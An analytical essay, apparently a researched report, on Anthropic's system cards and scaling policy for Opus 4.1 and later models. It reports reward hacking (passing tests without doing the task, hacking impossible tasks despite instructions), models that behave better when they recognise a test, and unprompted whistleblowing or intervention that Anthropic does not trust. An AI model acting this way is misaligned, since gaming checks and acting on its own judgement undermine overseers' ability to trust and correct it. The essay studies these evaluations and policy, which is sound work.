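For Opus 4.1, Anthropic instead scored the transcripts from the behavioural audit on four more measures: unprompted positive emotion, unprompted negative emotion, spiritual statements and "actively admirable" behaviour. Spiritual statements had been of interest since May, when pairs of Opus 4 copies left to talk freely tended to drift into expressions of gratitude and cosmic unity. In August, spiritual statements and expressions of emotion were rare, and none of the four measures changed clearly from Opus 4.

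The scorer, which Anthropic had built on Opus 4, labelled many conversations "admirable", and Anthropic's discussion implies that the score for this rose. The model often earned the label by protecting vulnerable users or resisting misuse constructively, but the scorer also gave credit for whistleblowing and for stepping in to stop ongoing misuse. This concerned Anthropic, because it had not trained the model to do these things and does not trust the model's judgement about when to intervene. Anthropic added that whistleblowing had not increased and so could not explain the change in the score. The episode illustrates the problem with using closely related models as judges, since a scorer built on Opus 4 gave credit for behaviour that Anthropic had already flagged as a risk in Opus 4.

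Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 raised no significant new welfare concerns. The company declined to say whether the model's statements reflect conscious feelings, but treated them as preliminary evidence about welfare and as possible signs of misalignment.

Ten days after the release of Opus 4.1, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) announced that both models could close a chat in the company's consumer apps when a user is persistently harmful or abusive. Claude may do this only after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or at the user's request, and not when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can start a new chat at once or edit an earlier message. Anthropic called this a low-cost precaution in case the models' welfare matters. It cited earlier tests of Opus 4, including simulated conversations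 in which that model tended to leave harmful exchanges when it could, but no separate tests of Opus 4.1.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means satisfying the letter of a task without doing what was intended. A coding model might write a program that simply returns the answers its tests expect, for example. Anthropic measured it in six ways:

| Model | Coding tasks, flagged by classifier | Coding tasks, hidden tests | Impossible tasks, minimal instructions | Impossible tasks, told not to hack | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Average |
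|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 12% | 14% | 52% | 18% | 10% | 3% | 18.2% |
| Opus 4 | 9% | 13% | 51% | 19% | 15% | 2% | 18.2% |
| Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% | 51% | 7% | 13% | 2% | 14.8% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 44% | 23% | 78% | 80% | 54% | 4% | 47.2% |

The coding tasks are hard problems on which models tend to cheat. A classifier checks the solutions for cheating, and hidden tests check whether they work beyond the examples visible to the model. The impossible tasks can't be solved because of a bug, a missing dependency or some other obstacle, so the only honest response is to report failure. The 19% figure for Opus 4 when told not to hack has been corrected. The last two measures track hacking in Anthropic's training environments.

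The six rates average 18.2% for both Opus models, but Opus 4.1 did worse on four measures and better on only two. The averages match mainly because Opus 4.1's rate was five points lower in one training environment. Without that environment, the average would be 19.8% for Opus 4.1 and 18.8% for Opus 4. Anthropic called the two models very similar but inferred from the slight regressions that Opus 4.1 "may be somewhat more likely to hack" in real use. That inference seems fair, because the biggest improvement came in an environment used for training, which is a weaker guide to behaviour in customers' projects than the other tests are.

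Anthropic's caption describes Sonnet 4 as the model least prone to hacking in every category. This is a small error, because Opus 4.1 had a lower rate in the first training environment (10%, compared with 13% for Sonnet 4).

The models differed more when Anthropic scored them again in September on versions of the tests that generally provoke more hacking. When told explicitly not to hack impossible tasks, Opus 4.1 did so 45% of the time, compared with 30% for Opus 4. In August, Opus 4.1 had been one point ahead on this measure. Anthropic uses it to test how well a model follows instructions, which it had listed among Opus 4.1's improvements. On the other September measures, Opus 4.1 did better on three and slightly worse on one. Anthropic designs these tests to provoke cheating, so the rates don't show how often it happens in normal use.

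### How later assessments extended these methods

For Sonnet 4.5 in September, Anthropic expanded the audit to about 400 scenario instructions and 18 criteria, with the auditor and the judge now based on Opus 4.1. It also added a realism filter, a separate copy of Opus 4.1 that could reject an implausible message before the auditor sent it. The filter reduced signs of test awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. The August audit had no such filter, so it may have slightly understated bad behaviour.

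Anthropic also ran a smaller version of the audit with OpenAI and Google models among the auditors and judges, to reduce bias from Claude models judging one another. Anthropic expanded the welfare scores to include the model's attitude toward itself and its situation.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, offered a way to detect when a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic identified internal patterns in Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often, but still behaved at least about as well as Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. In a later system card, Anthropic supplemented the audit with automated monitoring of the model's use inside the company and a review of its training data. It also had Claude review the assessment.

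## How much documentation later incremental releases receive

Anthropic also used the Opus 4.1 addendum to correct its May system card. For impossible coding tasks with an explicit instruction not to cheat, the May card gave reward-hacking rates of 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. In a footnote to the addendum, Anthropic changed these to 19% and 7%. A customer who relied on the May card would have thought that Opus 4 ignored the instruction half as often as Sonnet 4, when it did so almost three times as often.

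In another footnote, Anthropic corrected the scores for two of the five criteria in the test where a model designs DNA fragments to evade gene-synthesis screening. It replaced the wrong scores for all models without restating them. Much of the test's reassurance came from these two criteria, because Opus 4.1 was still far from reliably meeting either one.

Readers who opened only the May card at first missed both corrections. Anthropic corrected the reward-hacking figures there on 2 September, four weeks after the addendum and more than three months after first publishing them. The card's changelog lists this fix but none for the synthesis-screening scores.

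Later corrections came faster. Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, on 7 April 2026. The next day it removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to the new model. It also updated the findings of Eleos AI Research, the outside welfare group, to match the latest version of the group's report. The changelog for Claude Opus 4.8 lists only one change, about a token limit, made six days after release. In June, Anthropic made a more serious correction to the card for Claude Fable 5, whose summary had given the model's alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low".

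Anthropic still revises old results in new system cards. In February 2026, for example, it warned that some prompt-injection figures might differ from those in earlier cards because it had helped fix the benchmark's grading. Readers who want the most accurate figure for an old model may have to look in a newer model's card.

### Full cards for small steps

Anthropic had already written addenda for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and for an upgraded version that October. Since Opus 4.1, it has published full system cards even for modest upgrades.

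| Release | Date | Length | Main comparison | Anthropic's finding on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 22 pages | Opus 4 | Not "notably more capable" |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | Over 130 pages | Opus 4.6 | Not "notably more capable" |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Over 240 pages | Mythos Preview | Does not advance the frontier |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Over 190 pages | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not more capable overall |
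| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Over 200 pages | Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | Advances the frontier |

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity for vetted users.

Much of the extra length covers subjects that Anthropic treated briefly in August 2025. The alignment assessment for Opus 4.8 is about 70 pages long, up from about four in the addendum, and the dangerous-capability section is 36 pages, up from six. Anthropic also published at least seven cards between 7 April and 1 September 2026, or about one every three and a half weeks.

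Of the later releases, Sonnet 4.6 had the assessment most similar in method to Opus 4.1's. It came out a week before Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy, so the old rule still applied. Anthropic followed the "Preliminary Assessment Process", which again meant automated tests with no uplift trials or expert red-teaming. But it tested several versions of the model, including one without safety training, and generally reported the highest score among them. This avoided the uneven comparison that had made Opus 4.1 look weaker than Opus 4 on a virology task.

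A release's version number is a poor guide to how much testing it received. The biology results for Opus 5, a whole-number release, come from automated tests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also ran expert red-teaming and an exercise in which biologists worked with the model for 16 hours. Anthropic explains in both cards that it may omit costly work such as uplift trials for models that do not "push the frontier", because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. It used the same reasoning for the Opus 4.1 tests and now applies it to models below its best.

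### From the predecessor to the strongest model

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.1 was only slightly better than the model it replaced. For Sonnet 4.6, it argued instead that the model was no better than Opus 4.6, a larger model it had just assessed. A model can meet this second standard even if it improves greatly on its own predecessor. Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 13.6% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic called the model's gains over Sonnet 4.5 substantial, but Opus 4.6 had already scored 68.8% on the benchmark.

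The argument is sound if a model less capable than an acceptable one, under the same safeguards, adds little risk. It works less well when the new model is weaker only on average. Anthropic wrongly wrote in its summary that Sonnet 4.6 scored below earlier models in all its CBRN evaluations. Its detailed results show that Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.84 on one virology task, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, though the difference is small and two other earlier models scored higher than both.

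The ranking can also depend on how Anthropic runs a test. On the older version of a virology test with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the software, Mythos 5 led 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and for Opus 5 it cited additional evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this area. Still, a claim that one model is "no more capable" than another needs better support than a few close scores.

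The risks Anthropic has to consider also depend on who can use a model. Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview, but its release to the general public meant that Anthropic had to consider two more ways a misaligned model might cause harm, which a capability comparison would not have revealed. Such a model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments.

Finally, the comparison only works if the strongest model is itself safely below the threshold. By February 2026, Sonnet 4.6 had passed most of the cutoffs that Anthropic used as early proxies for its lower AI research threshold, and Opus 4.6 generally scored higher. Anthropic still didn't believe that either model had reached the threshold, but it described Sonnet 4.6 as in a "gray zone" and had already put the protections for that threshold in place. Comparison with a stronger or similar model had supported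 a fairly clear conclusion for Opus 4.1, but for Sonnet 4.6 it mostly showed that the model was no more likely than Opus 4.6 to have reached the threshold.

### Risk Reports under version 3 of the policy

Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped the rule on "notably more capable" models and stopped tying the main risk assessment to model releases. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

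A Risk Report goes further than a system card. Anthropic has to describe each threat, the evidence on each model and the safeguards, then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can also request an outside review.

Between these reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Version 3.4 does not quantify "significantly", whereas version 2.2 set numerical limits. Anthropic has a related duty for internal models whose misalignment or research risks significantly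 exceed those already analysed.

Version 3.3 had changed the comparison in May. Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared a new model only with those in the latest Risk Report. Suppose that report covers model A. Anthropic then releases model B, a large improvement, and discusses its risks in a system card. Later it releases model C, which is slightly better than B. Version 3.1 would require a discussion of C's risks because C is far ahead of A, but version 3.3 would not, because Anthropic has already analysed B.

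Each published analysis can now move the baseline. This spares Anthropic from repeating an analysis, but it weakens version 2.2's protection against the build-up of small gains, because a series of small steps may never require a separate analysis. The policy sets no minimum depth for an analysis that moves the baseline. The six-month limit on Risk Reports restricts how far the baseline can drift, since Anthropic must by then assess every model that is still publicly available.

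Anthropic released Opus 4.8 two days after the change took effect. It judged the model less capable than Mythos Preview, whose risks it had already analysed, so the policy did not require a new risk analysis. Anthropic published one anyway, just as it had run optional tests on Opus 4.1.

A release like Opus 4.1 would not trigger a separate analysis under version 3.4 of the policy either, but it would have to appear in a Risk Report within about half a year. The policy mentions system cards but does not require one for each release. Anthropic describes publishing them as its practice. In May it wrote that it publishes a card with "each major model release", and by July it had broadened this by dropping the word "major".

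### OpenAI's practice and the law

OpenAI has varied its format more. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. That reason would not have applied to Opus 4.1, which was Anthropic's most capable model at release. For GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI wrote a short addendum to its GPT-5 card, with new scores on harmful content, added tests on mental health and emotional reliance, and brief conclusions on dangerous capabilities. A month later it published an update to the same card for GPT-5.2 that included results from dangerous-capability tests. The GPT-5.1 addendum is the nearest equivalent to Anthropic's, though Anthropic gave more detail on dangerous capabilities.

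These choices were all voluntary, but the law now limits them. The research centre GovAI writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that company policies such as Anthropic's became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The act does not define "substantially modified", but these large developers must explain in a published framework how they decide whether a model qualifies.

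Opus 4.1 came out before the act applied. If the act had applied, Anthropic could have argued that a modest upgrade was not a substantial modification. If that argument had failed, the addendum would have supplied most of the required material on risk but not some simpler items, such as supported languages and a way to contact the company. Anthropic included both in the Opus 4.8 card, probably because of the act, which allows a system card to serve as the transparency report.

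The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic has signed, requires developers to send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. Developers must update the report if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. One example in the Code is further training that materially changes the model's capabilities. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before release. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

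The EU duties behind the Code began on 2 August 2025, three days before Anthropic released Opus 4.1, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Opus 4.1 therefore had to comply at once only if it counts as a new model rather than a version of Opus 4. Anthropic could have cited its finding of no significant differences on the ASL-4 tests to argue against an immediate update, but the six-month rule would probably have required one later.

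Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for both regimes, and it affects what goes into the cards. In the Fable 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic reports what it calls an inconclusive result against a threshold for harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the Code but not in Anthropic's own policy.

### Short reports or long ones

Long and frequent cards are hard to read. Opus 4.8 came six weeks after Opus 4.7, and in *Claude Opus 4.8* Mowshowitz complained about "another 244 page system card" and decided to cover mainly what had changed. His review of the September release, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, also focuses on changes. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences in its section on training. Anthropic listed the differences in the Opus 4.1 addendum, but readers of these later cards have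 to find them for themselves.

Frequent rounds of testing also take up staff time, which was one reason Anthropic lengthened the interval between them in 2024. In version 3.4, it allowed a gap between a Risk Report's cut-off date and publication so that it could be thorough without adding recent changes at short notice.

Old tests can also stay in the cards after they have stopped being useful. In September 2026, Anthropic was still reporting the synthesis-screening test "for completeness", although it planned to retire the test and had come to doubt that the scores show whether a design would work biologically. Anthropic had corrected the scores for this same test in the Opus 4.1 addendum.

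The best argument for a broad assessment is that upgrades can make a model worse in ways a capability comparison doesn't measure. Opus 4.8 was less robust against prompt injection than Opus 4.7, though Anthropic's safeguards closed the gap in practice. Fable 5.1's underlying model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models. The Opus 4.1 addendum gave no figures on prompt injection, so a decline like Opus 4.8's could have been hard to see there.

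Tests with people can also reveal things that automated scores miss. In the 16-hour exercise with Fable 5.1's underlying model, five biologists each worked with an AI specialist on protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish plans by plant-disease specialists from plans by general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic concluded that the model largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise in this scenario, although specialists still noticed technical problems that it missed.

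An addendum also depends on its parent document staying valid, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which now depends on whether a model can replace scarce world-class experts. Anthropic considered this a clarification that left its earlier conclusions intact. Even so, an addendum like Opus 4.1's could have referred readers to a definition that no longer applied.

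Anthropic's risk ratings can also change for reasons that have little to do with capability. In July it rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 "very low", as it had for Fable 5. With Fable 5.1 in September, it raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain after disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity tests, which it had discussed in its August Risk Report. A rule that requires a new analysis only after a jump in capability would not have prompted this change. A regular report on all models is better suited to such changes, and Anthropic could have published the new rating in a short addendum just as well as in a 200-page card.

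Neither format solves the problem that Mowshowitz raised about the biology tests for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. He wanted to know how high a result would have counted as crossing the threshold for novel weapons, and he was "not convinced" that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. Graders estimated that reproducing teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made frequent errors of judgement. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement would have done so, but he expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures.

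His worry is reasonable, because Anthropic's case relies heavily on those failures continuing. Someone might also overcome them by using better tools or methods with a model that has already been released. Because there would be no new release to document, the public-release trigger in version 3.4 would not apply, and Anthropic might not have to publish anything about the change until its next Risk Report, up to six months later.
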